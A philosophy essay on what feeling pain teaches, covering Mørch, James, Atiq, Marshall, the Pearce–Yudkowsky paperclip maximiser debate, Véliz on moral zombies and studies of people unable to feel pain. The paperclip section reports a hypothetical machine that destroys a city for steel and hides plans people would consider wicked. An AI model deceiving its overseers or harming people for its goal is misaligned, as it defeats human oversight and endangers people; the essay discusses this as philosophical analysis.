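Mørch thinks that the doctor learns at the stove why people try to avoid pain, which no physical science could have taught her. The doctor's files already contained an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles. But all such explanations end in the laws of physics, and nobody can say why the most basic laws hold. Deriving them from a deeper law would only raise the same question about that law. Mørch calls an explanation "ultimate" if it leaves no further question of this kind. She argues that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, and that someone who knows how it feels won't go on to ask why that feeling makes people avoid it.

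Mørch's other example is Maya, who has never felt pain and, unlike Mary, has never studied its effects. Maya doesn't even know that people avoid it. One day she steps barefoot on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could predict immediately that she, and anyone else who felt this, would try to avoid it in future unless they had some reason not to. Scientists can't discover a law of physics that way. They have to generalise from repeated observations, which is called induction, or derive the law from others established by induction.

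The argument can be set out as follows.

1. A person can learn every physical fact without having any particular experience.
2. Nothing she learns in this way gives an ultimate explanation of a regularity in nature, or lets her predict one without induction.
3. Knowing how pain feels does both for one regularity, that pain makes people try to avoid it.
4. Knowledge that does both must be knowledge of an explanatory fact, which here is that pain has the power to make people try to avoid it.
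5. So some explanatory facts are not physical facts.

The regularity in step 3 has apparent exceptions. People put up with the sting of a cleaned wound, and some seek out pain for the pleasure that comes with it. Mørch replies that they always have a further motive. People don't need to believe that pain is dangerous to avoid it, since they take painkillers for headaches they know to be harmless. A man who knows that he is paralysed may stop trying to escape pain, so Mørch can limit the claim to people who think they have some chance of succeeding. She can also limit it to agents if Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are possible. These are conscious creatures who contemplate the weather and never try to do anything. To deal with pain asymbolia, she limits the claim to pain that is unpleasant. These limits are reasonable, and none of them defines pain as whatever people avoid. But Maya could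 hardly have worked them all out from one sore foot, so her prediction is rougher than the regularity that Mørch ends up defending.

A physicalist might object to step 2 that physical properties can explain regularities too, as solidity explains why solid objects don't pass through one another. Mørch answers that this explanation works only if "solid" means something like "unable to pass through other solid things". If someone points at a brick and calls its solidity "that property", they can imagine bricks with that property passing through each other. But when the doctor points to her burn and says "this feeling", she still can't imagine it attracting people by how it feels.

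Mørch admits that someone could conceive of pain having no effects, or having them only because of some outside law. She claims that *if* pain produces effects because of how it feels, the effect must be an attempt to avoid it. By contrast, even if we assume that billiard balls have powers of their own, we can imagine them jumping over each other when they meet. She then argues that pain does appear to have the power to produce avoidance to anyone who is in it, and that people should trust appearances unless they have a reason not to. Jackson's film example is meant to give them a reason, since a fist on screen also appears to move the head it hits. But the film misleads only people who don't know about projectors, and the two sides disagree about whether pain has anything corresponding to a projector.

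The predictive ability that Lewis described could explain Maya's success more simply, since an ability needn't involve any new fact. Mørch grants that evolution might have given people such an ability. Babies, for example, seem to expect objects not to affect each other at a distance, perhaps innately. But she points out that people can imagine action at a distance if they try, and see no particular reason why it should be impossible. So an inborn expectation might explain why Maya makes the right prediction, but not why it makes sense to her.

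### Where Maya's prediction comes from

Maya has probably pulled her foot off the nail by the time she makes her prediction, so she might simply be generalising from one observation of pain leading to avoidance. Mørch's second version of the story seems to rule this out. In it, Maya has trained herself to control her reflexes. She takes hold of an electric wire to find out what pain is like, and keeps hold until the current stops. She never sees the pain make her let go, but Mørch thinks she would still infer that it would have done so if she hadn't been determined to endure it.

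In this version, Maya does not move but still feels the urge to. She needs her determination only because she badly wants to let go, and Mørch herself says people can always detect such urges in themselves. So Maya could still be generalising from one case, in which she felt pain and wanted it to stop.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose that the first time Maya smelled cinnamon, she wanted to stand on one leg. She wouldn't expect cinnamon to affect everyone like that, and might wonder if she was ill. But after the nail, she expects other people to react as she did. She seems to see a connection between the pain and the urge it caused that she doesn't see between the smell and the urge to stand on one leg, as Mørch would predict.

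But the doctor may see a connection because the urge is part of what she means by "this". If the hurting already includes a felt push to get away, predicting that whoever feels it will try to get away takes no special insight, and the explanation starts to look like the one about solid objects. Mørch could reply that feeling pushed is different from trying to escape, and that the push makes sense of the trying because of how it feels. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the doctor less to discover at the stove. She had never felt anything bad, but she had often felt urges, such as the urge to laugh during a meeting. If felt urges explain why people try to escape, she already knew a good part of what Mørch says she learned.

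Deciding between these accounts would require a person who felt ordinary, unpleasant pain but had no urge to be rid of it. Mørch says there is no evidence of such people, and if she is right about pain, no such person could exist. The case for Maya's special insight is therefore suggestive but doesn't rule out the rival explanation.

The doctor didn't need Maya's prediction, because the doctor's files already contained it. Real doctors have incomplete files, so they might find such a prediction useful. Suppose a new sleeping pill causes a kind of restlessness that the trial's questionnaire doesn't cover. A researcher who tried the pill could guess, before any patient had stopped taking it, that patients would. She could do this whether she understood the power of the feeling or merely generalised from her own wish never to take another. Either way, she should check with a few other people,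 in case the pill affects her unusually.

Even if Mørch's argument succeeds, it shows only that pain makes us try to act. What it is like to try to sign a form doesn't guarantee that a hand will move. She accepts that her argument is compatible with a strange sort of epiphenomenalism in which pain produces mental efforts that have no physical effects. The doctor would try to sign, but her brain alone would move the pen. Mørch finds this even less elegant than the usual kind, in which feelings don't affect anything. The argument is also compatible with interactionism, on which non-physical feelings affect brain events, but that view must deny that physical regularities are enough to explain what happens in the brain. She prefers Russellian monism, on which pain could be one of the powers underlying those regularities. Physics could then be a complete account of which events follow which without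 including what makes them do so.

### James on pleasure and survival

In the nineteenth century, T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work but has no influence on it. William James set out to refute this "automaton-theory" in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He observed that pleasures generally come from what is good for the body, such as food when hungry or rest when tired, and pains from what harms it, such as burns, poison and suffocation. Herbert Spencer and others had explained this by natural selection, which would eliminate any breed of animal that enjoyed serious harm. James gave the example of an animal that liked suffocating enough to hold its head under water, which would die within minutes.

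But the explanation works only if the pleasure makes the animal put its head under. If feelings have no effects, James argued, burns could have felt delightful and breathing agonizing, and animals would have survived just as well. So the match between feelings and benefits is evidence that feelings have effects. He knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, but thought they involved experiences that weren't vital or weren't universal. He cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

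Jackson's polar bear example doesn't answer this argument. It shows how evolution could produce something useless along with something useful, but not why a useless feeling would suit its cause so well. The reason a thick coat is heavy is obvious, but it is much less clear why injury should feel bad rather than good if the feeling makes no difference.

James also observed that consciousness is most intense when someone hesitates, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit. He took this as a sign that feelings help people choose. This evidence is weaker, because an automatist can reply that hesitation involves more brain activity and that the extra consciousness merely accompanies it.

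James's argument from survival also takes for granted that pain tends to repel. Suppose feelings do have effects, but pleasure drives animals away from things and pain draws them closer. Evolution would then favour animals that felt delight when burned, because the delight would make them pull away. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* makes a similar point about "pain-pleasure inverts", who would pass on their genes as well as anyone else so long as they ate and reproduced. Natural selection therefore can't explain why burns hurt unless pain already tends to repel. *Psychophysical Harmony* notes that Robinson (2007) and Corabi (2014) gave similar replies to James.

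Mørch's theory could fill the gap, since it says that pain couldn't attract anyone by how it feels. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch argues that this best explains why feelings fit behaviour, which would otherwise seem a fortunate accident. *Psychophysical Harmony* grants that it is at least hard to imagine pain making people try to prolong it. But it is easy to imagine pain putting out a candle on the other side of the world, or moving particles in the brain in ways that don't help anyone escape. A gap therefore remains between trying and moving, and Mørch admits that her argument stops there. Russellian monists would have to explain why the effort to let go of a pan underlies a hand that opens rather than one that grips harder.

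Physicalists may think they can avoid the problem. If pain is the brain state that makes people pull away, it couldn't have had any other effect. *Psychophysical Harmony* accepts that this would explain the fit between how pain feels and what it does, but objects that nobody could have known which state pain would turn out to be before looking at the evidence. Most of the candidates would have fitted badly, so it concludes that a good fit was as surprising on physicalism as on dualism. The physicalist can reply that some of these states were never real candidates. If part of what people mean by "pain" is a state that makes them want it to stop, then pain could never have turned out to be a state that made them want more. This reply seems right for anyone who accepts that account of the word, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks "pain" refers only to how it feels.

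*Psychophysical Harmony* concludes that the fit between feelings and behaviour is evidence for God, who would have a reason to bring it about. In its illustration, someone who initially thinks theism a tenth as probable as atheism, and the fit 50 times as likely if theism is true, should come to think theism five times as probable as atheism, since 50 × 1/10 = 5. Someone who started at a thousandth would end up at a twentieth. A physicalist who thinks that pain was bound to fit behaviour would replace the 50 with a number close to 1. Bradford Saad has instead proposed a law of nature on which an experience causes, within certain limits, whatever physical response it makes most appropriate. If there were such a law, the doctor's burn would have helped to produce her signature because pain is a good reason to relieve pain.

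Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, gives a less ambitious account that appeals to learning by association. He thinks such learning can also explain some of the structure of experience, such as why people hear pitches as running from low to high but don't see hues in any such order. He says his account appears compatible with physicalism, dualism and panpsychism (the view that consciousness is found throughout nature), but not with epiphenomenalism, so he agrees with James that feelings have effects. Illusionists have no fit to explain, because they think there is no phenomenal character that could have failed to match what people do. Pautz considers illusionism as one response to the coincidence.

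### Causing a choice and justifying it

In a hypothetical world, feelings have no effects and are the reverse of ours. When the doctor in that world touches the pan, she feels bliss. Her brain is just like the real doctor's, so she still snatches her hand away, swears, and writes in her notes that the pain was appalling. A week later she moves £20,000 to pain relief. Because her patients' feelings are also reversed, the money is spent on taking away their pleasure.

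The two doctors' decisions have the same physical causes, but one does good and the other does harm, only because their patients feel differently. By hypothesis, those feelings didn't influence either doctor. So a feeling can help determine whether a choice is right even if it didn't help cause the choice.

The same is true of things other than feelings. A farmer sees his barometer fall and brings in the hay before a storm. The storm justifies his effort but can't have caused it, because the storm hadn't happened yet. A drop in air pressure caused both the reading and the storm. The farmer isn't just lucky, because storms have followed low readings before, and he remembers how they soaked his hay.

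If feelings are epiphenomenal, the doctor resembles the farmer in that something in Ben's brain causes both his pain and the groans that lead her to treat him, and his pain justifies the treatment. But while past storms left the farmer with wet hay, past pains, as distinct from the brain states behind them, would have had no effect on the doctor. Her memories and notes would be the same even if all the feelings had been reversed. This is the strongest reason to reject epiphenomenalism about pain, or at least to doubt that anyone who accepts it can explain how the burn made her a better judge. It gives no reason to think that Ben's pain doesn't matter.

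If physicalists or Russellian monists are right, the hurtfulness of the burn may have helped cause her decision, but that doesn't make the decision a good one. The burn could also have led to a bad decision, for example by making her so afraid of hot pans that she banned cooked food from the ward. The finance officer can ask how many hours of pain the £20,000 would prevent and how many people would go without hearing aids, whatever caused her decision.

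## Whether knowing another's suffering must move one to relieve it

The finance officer could believe everything the doctor tells him about burns and still refuse to move the £20,000. Suppose he has no better use for the money. He agrees that burns are agonising and that agony is bad for whoever is in it, but he doesn't care what happens to burned people. He may just be callous, but many people suspect that he must be missing something, and that he would move the money if he really knew what the patients were going through. Sharon Street has called an explanation of exactly what mistake such a person makes the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics.

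Kahane's argument doesn't explain this, because it was about a person's reasons to avoid her own pain. The officer can agree that the doctor has a reason to keep her hand off the pan and still ask why Ben's kidney stone should matter to him.

### Atiq's argument

A follower of Plato might tell the officer that he hasn't seen the Good, and a follower of Hobbes might tell him that he would be happier if he behaved better. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq complains that such answers mostly convince people who already care about morality. He wants premises that a sceptic could accept for reasons unconnected with ethics, and he takes them from the theory of acquaintance. One argument for that theory uses the case of a woman with perfectly reliable blindsight, who forms true beliefs about where the furniture is without any visual experience of it. She seems to lack something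 worth having if one wants to know the world, and defenders of acquaintance say it is knowledge of the things themselves.

Applied to the officer, Atiq's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who is suffering is directly aware of a particular pain and of a particular felt aversion to it.
2. Nothing about how a pain or an aversion feels marks it as belonging to one person and not another.
3. So if the officer were directly aware of Ben's pain and Ben's aversion, he would experience the aversion as his own.
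4. To experience an aversion as one's own is to be averse to its object, which here is Ben's pain.
5. So anyone directly aware of Ben's suffering would be averse to Ben's pain.
6. The officer isn't averse to Ben's pain, so there is something he doesn't know.

Step 1 is partly a definition, since Atiq uses "suffering" to mean pain together with a felt aversion to it. A patient with asymbolia who laughs when a needle goes into her palm isn't suffering in this sense, and being aware of her pain wouldn't move anyone to relieve it. Atiq therefore doesn't have to decide what asymbolia shows about pain, but in his argument the motive to relieve suffering comes from the aversion.

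For step 2, Atiq cites David Hume, who said that when he looked inward he found heat, cold, love, hatred or pain, but never a self that had them. Atiq also offers a weaker claim for readers who think Hume went too far. People may be aware of themselves as having a headache without finding anything in the headache itself that marks it as theirs. It is hard to imagine a pain in an ankle that nobody feels, so pains do seem to need someone to feel them, but it doesn't follow that a particular pain could only be felt by the person who has it. Atiq thinks we can imagine two people who share part of a brain and feel one headache, each taking it to be her own.

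The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are linked by a band of tissue, may come close to this. When something hurts one twin's body, both cry, and a film shows them howling at the same moment during a headache. Shortly before, Krista had said that her sister had a headache. Atiq can accept that remark, because he allows that someone may feel a pain as her own while believing it is in another person's body.

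The officer could be averse to Ben's pain and still do nothing about it. Atiq adds that the aversion must outweigh the officer's other desires, and that he must be willing to take the means to his ends. He must also want to stay aware of what Ben is feeling, since otherwise he could end his own discomfort by breaking the connection and leave Ben in pain.

### Whose pain the aversion is about

Atiq and Duncan point out in *I Feel Your Pain* that a man who says "I have that shirt too" usually means that he owns a shirt like yours, not that he is part-owner of yours. Similarly, the officer might feel the very pain that Ben feels, or a different pain just like it. In either case the match could be complete or partial.

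Many philosophers hold that an experience is partly defined by who has it, so two people can't feel the very same pain. On this view, even twins who shared all the relevant brain tissue would have two separate pains that felt alike. Step 5 would then describe what followed from something impossible, and it would be odd to call the officer ignorant for lacking knowledge that nobody could have, just as no one is ignorant for not knowing the largest prime number. The argument is stronger if experiences are defined by the brain states behind them, since the twins might then share a pain. But Atiq himself thinks it unlikely that anyone has ever been directly aware of another person's suffering.

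People can have pains that resemble one another's, but resemblance isn't enough to establish step 5 of Atiq's argument. If a machine gave the officer a pain exactly like Ben's, the officer would be averse to the pain in his own side and would have a strong motive to take the painkiller himself.

Empathy raises the same difficulty. Atiq says that the distress people feel at another's suffering approximates acquaintance with it, because the distress is unpleasant too. Suppose the officer visits the ward, hears Ben groan and feels sick. He could stop feeling sick by helping Ben or by going back to his desk. Atiq answers that leaving would be an intellectual failing, related to wishful thinking. The officer would be like a man who doesn't open a letter from the hospital because it may contain bad news. If the officer stayed to help, he would show what Atiq calls intellectual courage.

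That describes one kind of callousness well, as when people cross the road to avoid seeing a beggar. But it gives the officer only a weak reason to help. Suppose that helping would take 5 units of effort, while leaving would lose him only the value of the knowledge he would otherwise have had. Either would end his distress, so he does better by helping only if that knowledge is worth more than 5 units. Atiq holds that all knowledge is valuable for its own sake, but grants that a particular piece may not be worth much. If Ben's pain doubled, the officer's distress might double too, but either helping or leaving would still end it. He would have no more reason to stay than before, unless knowing about worse pain is worth more.

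Atiq can say that he aimed to show that indifference involves ignorance, not to work out how much anyone should help. But most people who want an answer for the officer want it to be that he should help because of how bad the pain is for Ben.

### Remembering pain without being moved

The officer might also have had a kidney stone, remember it vividly, believe that Ben's is about as bad, and still not care. That looks like a counterexample to the idea that knowing another's suffering must move one to relieve it. Atiq can reply that the officer only remembers the pain, and that acquaintance with a pain ends when the pain does. Besides, the officer was only ever acquainted with his own pain, not Ben's.

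This reply saves the argument, but it applies equally to everyone else on the ward. The nurse looking after Ben isn't directly aware of his pain either. If that makes the officer ignorant, she is ignorant too, and ignorance doesn't explain why she helps and he doesn't. Atiq can point to a difference of degree, since a distressed nurse is in a state somewhat like Ben's. But an experienced nurse may not be distressed at all, and may well do her job better as a result. She sees that Ben is due another dose and brings it promptly because she wants him to be comfortable.

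The argument also seems to work for pleasures, since Atiq says that people feel attractions as well as aversions. Suppose the man in the next bed dislikes Ben and enjoys hearing him groan. By the same argument, anyone directly aware of that enjoyment would be drawn to Ben's pain. The kindly nurse isn't drawn to it, so she is ignorant of something too. Atiq could accept this and reply that someone acquainted with both men would mostly want to help Ben, because Ben's aversion is much stronger than his neighbour's enjoyment. That is plausible for one neighbour, but less clear for a stadium full of people enjoying a fight. And if the nurse's ignorance isn't a moral failing, Atiq needs a further reason to say that the officer's is.

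### Compassion as perception

Colin Marshall, in a book on compassion and moral realism, makes a similar case without requiring anyone to share a pain. He argues that compassion is itself a way of perceiving other people's pains, pleasures and desires, so those who lack it are missing something however many facts they know. He calls what they miss being "in touch" with a property, which means experiencing it in a way that reveals what it is like in itself. Someone can learn that a coin is round by reading about it, but running a finger around its edge puts them in touch with its roundness. Likewise, the officer may know that Ben badly wants his pain to stop, but is in touch with that desire only if he feels some pull towards stopping the pain.

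On this view the colleague can be in touch with Ben's pain now, whereas on Atiq's he can only approximate the relevant knowledge. He needs to feel a matching push to end the pain, but not the stabbing in his side. The officer who remembers his own stone is not a counterexample, because he feels no such push on Ben's behalf. Marshall can also say that someone who feels sick and walks out is moved by his own discomfort, not by compassion, and that the calm nurse does want what Ben wants, though less desperately.

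Marshall therefore explains the difference between the nurse and the officer better than Atiq does. But he risks merely restating it, because saying that the officer lacks compassion adds little to saying that he isn't moved. Marshall's view is informative only if compassion is a kind of perception. One reason to doubt this is that the colleague would feel the same compassion if Ben were faking. That isn't decisive, because vision is a kind of perception even though people sometimes have visual experiences of things that aren't there.

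The officer may more simply grant that he is out of touch with Ben's pain and not mind, just as he is content to know about the smell from the drains through the plumber's report. Marshall has identified something the officer lacks, but learning this could change the officer's mind only if he wanted it.

### A machine that wants only paperclips

In 2013 two people argued about an imaginary agent even less likely than the officer to be moved by another's suffering. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by crazy88 (a pseudonym) and a co-author, introduced readers of LessWrong, a website about reasoning, to the theory of rational choice. In one example, a woman called Jane chooses a hamburger. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, objected in the comments that Jane wasn't rational, because she had ignored a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. HedWeb's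 *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) also presents his side of the argument.

A reader replied that rationality is about getting what you want, not about what you should want. Pearce answered by comparing other people to one's future self. In his example, Jill is tempted to spend her pension savings early. She can't feel now how much she will later want not to be poor, but it would be irrational to ignore that wish for that reason. If Jill owns slaves, she can't feel how much they want to be free either. Her present wish is more vivid to her than her future self's wish or the slaves' wish, but that doesn't make it stronger.

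This is a good argument against ignoring a preference just because it is hard to feel. But a selfish slave-owner might ignore a slave's preference because it isn't her own. Pearce would reject that reason too, since he thinks our ordinary beliefs about personal identity are false, but he would need a separate argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the artificial intelligence researcher who founded LessWrong, replied with the example of a paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. It would melt down a city for the steel, but without malice. In Hognotes' *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), an interviewer asks Alan Dawrst, who is devoted to reducing suffering, why people should care about suffering other than their own. Dawrst says only that many people do, that he is thankful for it, and that there is nothing he could say to persuade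 a paperclip maximiser.

Pearce argued that if the machine discovered what agony and bliss are like, it would revise its goals. He wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ* that the machine needs only to be good at predicting how many paperclips each action would lead to and at finding plans that would lead to a great many. To improve its own design, it must also be able to work out which other minds would be good at these things. Each ability requires only answering factual questions, and an engineer could then connect the answers to a motor that carries out the best plan. Someone who thinks that no such machine is possible has to say which of these questions a very intelligent machine couldn't answer. If there are none, great intelligence can be combined with a goal as pointless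 as making paperclips. This is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

Facts about happiness are no exception. In Yudkowsky's view, the machine could know exactly how much Pearce wants to be happy, and why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe, without being happy or sympathetic itself. Nothing a happy person did would ever surprise it. Like Lewis on the taste of Vegemite, Yudkowsky treats knowing as ruling out possibilities, and the machine would have none left to rule out. It would be like the doctor before her cure, except that she wanted to help people.

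Pearce compared the paperclip maximiser to an inventor working on a perpetual motion machine, who would stop if he understood the second law of thermodynamics. On this view, the maximiser would likewise stop if unbearable agony consumed it. But the comparison fails on the important point, because the inventor would learn that his plan can't give him what he wants, while the maximiser wouldn't learn from agony that it couldn't have more paperclips. It might stop anyway, as a prisoner under torture might betray a friend, but that would show that agony can overpower a goal, not that whoever had the goal was ignorant.

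Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting, having held a similar view in 1996. He suggested that when happiness seems desirable in itself, a person is mistaking her own motivation for a feature of the happiness. If she then uses empathy to imagine another mind that understands happiness, she imagines that mind being motivated too. Pearce objected that happiness and motivation can occur separately, as liking and wanting did in Berridge and Robinson's rats. People on heroin, for example, reportedly feel bliss without desire.

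This is a reasonable objection to treating happiness as only a motive, but it also weakens Pearce's case. If someone can feel bliss and want nothing, a machine could experience bliss and go on making paperclips. Pearce would do better to base his claim on agony, which is much harder to imagine without a wish for it to stop.

### If paperclips felt wonderful

One commenter turned Pearce's claim around, saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their ineffable appeal. Yudkowsky's machine needn't feel anything, but suppose another machine did, and paperclips felt as important to it as relief from agony does to a person. If nobody can fully understand a feeling without being moved by it, a person who fully understood this machine would start making paperclips. If she could understand it without doing so, the machine could also understand her pain without being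 moved to relieve it.

Pearce doubted that such a feeling could exist. He guessed that felt value has only one scale, from agony to bliss, and he asked how anything could matter to a creature that felt neither. Another commenter, Shminux, asked whether people should devote themselves to paperclips if making them gave the ultimate bliss. Pearce replied that the chemistry of bliss isn't tied to paperclips, so people could have the bliss without making them.

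Pearce also imagined a man whom scientists have conditioned, with electrodes in his brain, to adore paperclips. If they gave him drugs that blocked his brain's opioids and dopamine, the appeal would vanish and he would realise that it had never been in the paperclips. Agony, Pearce said, doesn't get its badness from anything else. A commenter called Sarokrae objected that this man isn't a paperclip maximiser, because he wants the feeling and would lose interest in paperclips if someone moved the electrodes. The machine in Yudkowsky's example has paperclips as its goal, not as a means to a feeling.

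Human compulsions are a more familiar test. A man may feel that it is terribly important to go back and check the gas. His sister, who has had the same compulsion, knows exactly how that feels but has no wish to check his gas. Pearce could fairly reply that she understands his anxiety and does want to relieve it. So the example doesn't refute him, but it shows that he has to separate what a feeling is like from what it moves someone to do, and an opponent can then make the same separation for pain.

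Pearce came close to accepting the parity. He said that if a special paperclip feeling existed, humans would be ignorant of it, and the remedy would be to add something to their brains so they could feel it. This is consistent, but it concedes a lot. A mind that felt both agony and the pull of paperclips would have to choose between them, and Pearce admitted that he was "floundering" over how. If such a mind gave an hour of agony a weight of 100 and each paperclip a weight of 1, it would permit an hour of agony in exchange for 101 paperclips, even though it understood the agony perfectly.

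### A sufferer inside the machine

A commenter called Kawoomba argued that to predict exactly what a person in pain will do, the machine might have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation was in pain. This seems to support Pearce's view, because part of the machine would then know what agony is like.

Another commenter replied that the simulated woman would have no access to the parts of the machine that choose its actions. Her screams wouldn't change what the machine did, just as painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock wouldn't make it swerve to miss someone's head when thrown. Similarly, many people in a hospital know what agony is like, but the finance officer may not.

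Pearce would have to answer that the pain and the planning must belong to a single mind. He thought that a machine might have both in one experience, as people see and hear at once, though he said that nobody knows how brains achieve this. Atiq's argument makes a similar assumption in step 3, where whoever is aware of the aversion is also the one who will act. But an engineer could build a machine in which simulated pain affected the choice of plan or one in which it didn't, and the second would predict people just as well.

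Perfect prediction may not require a simulated sufferer. A child might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, but someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get 5,050 without going through those steps. Nobody knows whether similar shortcuts exist for predicting a person in pain, but if they do, the machine could predict everything the person does without anything in it feeling pain.

### Psychopaths

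Shminux's human example was psychopaths, who can be very good at reading what other people feel and use that knowledge to get what they want. Pearce agreed that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, and that he knows his victims are suffering, unlike Descartes, who according to Pearce thought the dogs he cut open were machines.

Pearce nevertheless thought that psychopaths suffer from "a profound cognitive deficit". Each of us seems to be at the centre of the world. Most people realise, at least some of the time, that this is a trick of perspective, but a psychopath acts as if it were true. Pearce contrasted psychopaths with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He argued that someone who felt every other creature's pain in this way couldn't hurt anyone wantonly, because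 it would be like hurting themselves.

The charge of illusion doesn't seem right, because partiality can rest on a mistake but doesn't have to. A psychopath can know that he is one of eight billion people, none of them at the centre of anything, and still care only about himself. A mother who cares more for her own daughter than for other children needn't think her daughter is objectively more important.

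The mirror-touch example is more persuasive, but it brings back the difficulty about empathy. A man who felt the pain of every animal he saw killed couldn't work in a slaughterhouse, but he could stay away and pay someone else to work there. People also put themselves through pain for things they want, so if he wanted the money enough, he might put up with the slaughterhouse as a runner puts up with the last miles of a marathon.

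Pearce also argued that anyone who enjoys another person's panic misrepresents it, because there is nothing enjoyable about being panic-stricken. He compared such a person to a parent with an electrode in the brain that makes everything seem funny, even the parent's own child drowning. That parent has lost touch with what is happening. But a torturer may enjoy a prisoner's panic because he knows it is unbearable, and he would try something else if he thought the prisoner enjoyed it.

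A psychopath who felt little pain or fear might be indifferent to others' suffering partly from ignorance, like someone who has never been seasick and laughs at those who are. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation for a psychopath who feels pain intensely and still harms others.

### What "understand" means

Pearce suspected that he and Shminux meant different things by "understand". For Pearce, understanding bats means knowing what echolocation is like for a bat, and someone who could only predict where bats fly wouldn't understand them. Yudkowsky's machine understands people in the sense that it can model and predict them.

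In a comment on HedWeb, Pearce accepted that a "narrow" superintelligence could turn cows and people into paperclips without any insight into what this was like for them. He doubted that it deserved to be called superintelligent and wondered whether it was just malware, but the label would not change what happened to its victims. Pearce didn't identify any action that the machine would fail to predict because it had never felt pain. He gave no reason to think that feeling is necessary for prediction, though it may let humans predict with little effort.

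They still disagree about whether a mind that knew agony first-hand could be indifferent to it. Pearce held that being disturbing is part of what agony is, so nobody can feel it without being disturbed. He may well be right about a mind that is in agony. But the paperclip machine could feel agony for a minute, want desperately for it to end, and go back to work once it had. It would then remember what agony was like and know that other creatures were in it. The claim that it must now care about them is a further one, and the officer with the kidney stone seems to be a counterexample.

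Pearce could insist that a mind doesn't fully understand agony unless it goes on caring about everyone who feels it. By that definition, the officer doesn't understand Ben's pain. But the officer can accept the definition and reply that he isn't wrong about anything to do with Ben. To tell whether a stranger or a machine understood pain in this sense, we would first have to find out whether they cared.

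### Whether a moral agent has to feel

In a 2021 paper on what she calls moral zombies, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an algorithm that feels nothing can't be a moral agent. Her argument relies on a strong sense of "understand", in which one must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to inflict it on someone. She thinks an unfeeling algorithm's values could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. In her view, something that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons or be responsible for what it does. Some language models give up points in a game to avoid pain, but by this argument they still wouldn't be moral agents if they felt nothing.

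It is hard to believe that acting for moral reasons requires having felt pain, because the doctor would then not have been acting for moral reasons when she treated patients before her cure. She had never felt anything bad, but she was delighted when they recovered and gave up her holidays to look after them. Véliz's claim that valuing requires some kind of feeling is easier to accept, because the doctor could then value her patients' recovery through the pleasure she took in it, while her zombie twin couldn't.

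Others think moral reasoning doesn't require consciousness. To reason about who should get a painkiller, someone has to notice what is relevant, weigh it, treat like cases alike, and change her mind when she finds a counterexample. The zombie twin does all of this. If Ann's husband pointed out that the twin had misread a chart, she would admit it and reconsider. If she explained her reasoning in a letter, he could check every step without knowing whether she had felt anything while writing it. This seems right about reasoning, and Véliz can accept it because her claim is about understanding and responsibility.

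Neither view implies that a moral reasoner will help anyone. Yudkowsky said that his machine would know that it was making people unhappy and violating their strong preferences. It could work out which of its plans people would think wicked, and use that to decide which to hide. By contrast, a pump that releases painkiller whenever a patient's nerve signals rise would relieve a lot of pain without reasoning or feeling. How such systems treat patients depends on their goals and on what controls their actions.

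Feeling may matter more when something goes wrong. Suppose the zombie twin carelessly gives the dose to the wrong patient. The hospital can demand an explanation and retrain her, but she can't feel sorry, and no punishment would hurt her. She is responsible if responsibility only requires giving reasons and correcting mistakes, but not if it requires being able to feel guilt. A hospital that let an unfeeling program allocate painkillers might therefore want a person to answer for the results, even if it thought the program reasoned just as well.

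## Experiments on how experience changes judgements of pain

Psychologists have studied people born unable to feel pain. They have also made volunteers feel cold, tired or left out for a few minutes to see whether their judgements changed. These studies can show whether people who have felt something judge it differently from people who have only heard about it, and sometimes which group judges it better. They can't show whether the imaginary doctor who knows all of science but has never felt anything bad lacks a fact, an ability or a concept.

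### People born unable to feel pain

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, the condition the imaginary doctor has. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, explains that the patients had a rare inherited disorder of the small nerve fibres that usually carry pain signals, so the fault was in their nerves, not their brains. They didn't grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked and pinched them, or when something at 0°C or 50°C touched their skin.

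The patients and a large control group rated the pain of various situations from 1 to 10, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito. They also judged from people's faces how much pain they were in. Finally, they watched film clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar, and rated how much each one hurt. The clips didn't include the injured people's faces or cries.

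The patients rated the described situations no differently from the control group and were about as ready to see pain in a face. But they gave the accidents in the clips lower ratings on average, disagreed more with one another about them, and found them less upsetting to watch.

The patients could have learned from other people how bad the described situations were. Someone who has never felt a dentist's drill still knows from other people's stories that it is far worse than a mosquito bite. Anyone can also learn to recognize pain in a face. The clips provided neither kind of evidence, so the patients had to judge from the fall alone how much it hurt.

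Danziger and colleagues warn that people who have never felt pain might greatly underestimate it in such cases. That is likely but not certain, because the study compared the patients' ratings with other viewers' ratings, not with what the skateboarder felt, and healthy viewers may exaggerate the pain of a spectacular fall. But the patients also disagreed with each other about the same clips more than healthy viewers did, and if two people rate the same fall 3 and 8, at least one rating must be far off.

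Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher pain ratings, for both faces and accidents. The control group showed no such link. The researchers suggest that enough empathy can make up for never having felt pain, whereas most people can rely on their own past injuries. With only twelve patients, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the correlation. But the correlation probably isn't just due to emotional people tending to give high ratings, since the control group would then have shown it too.

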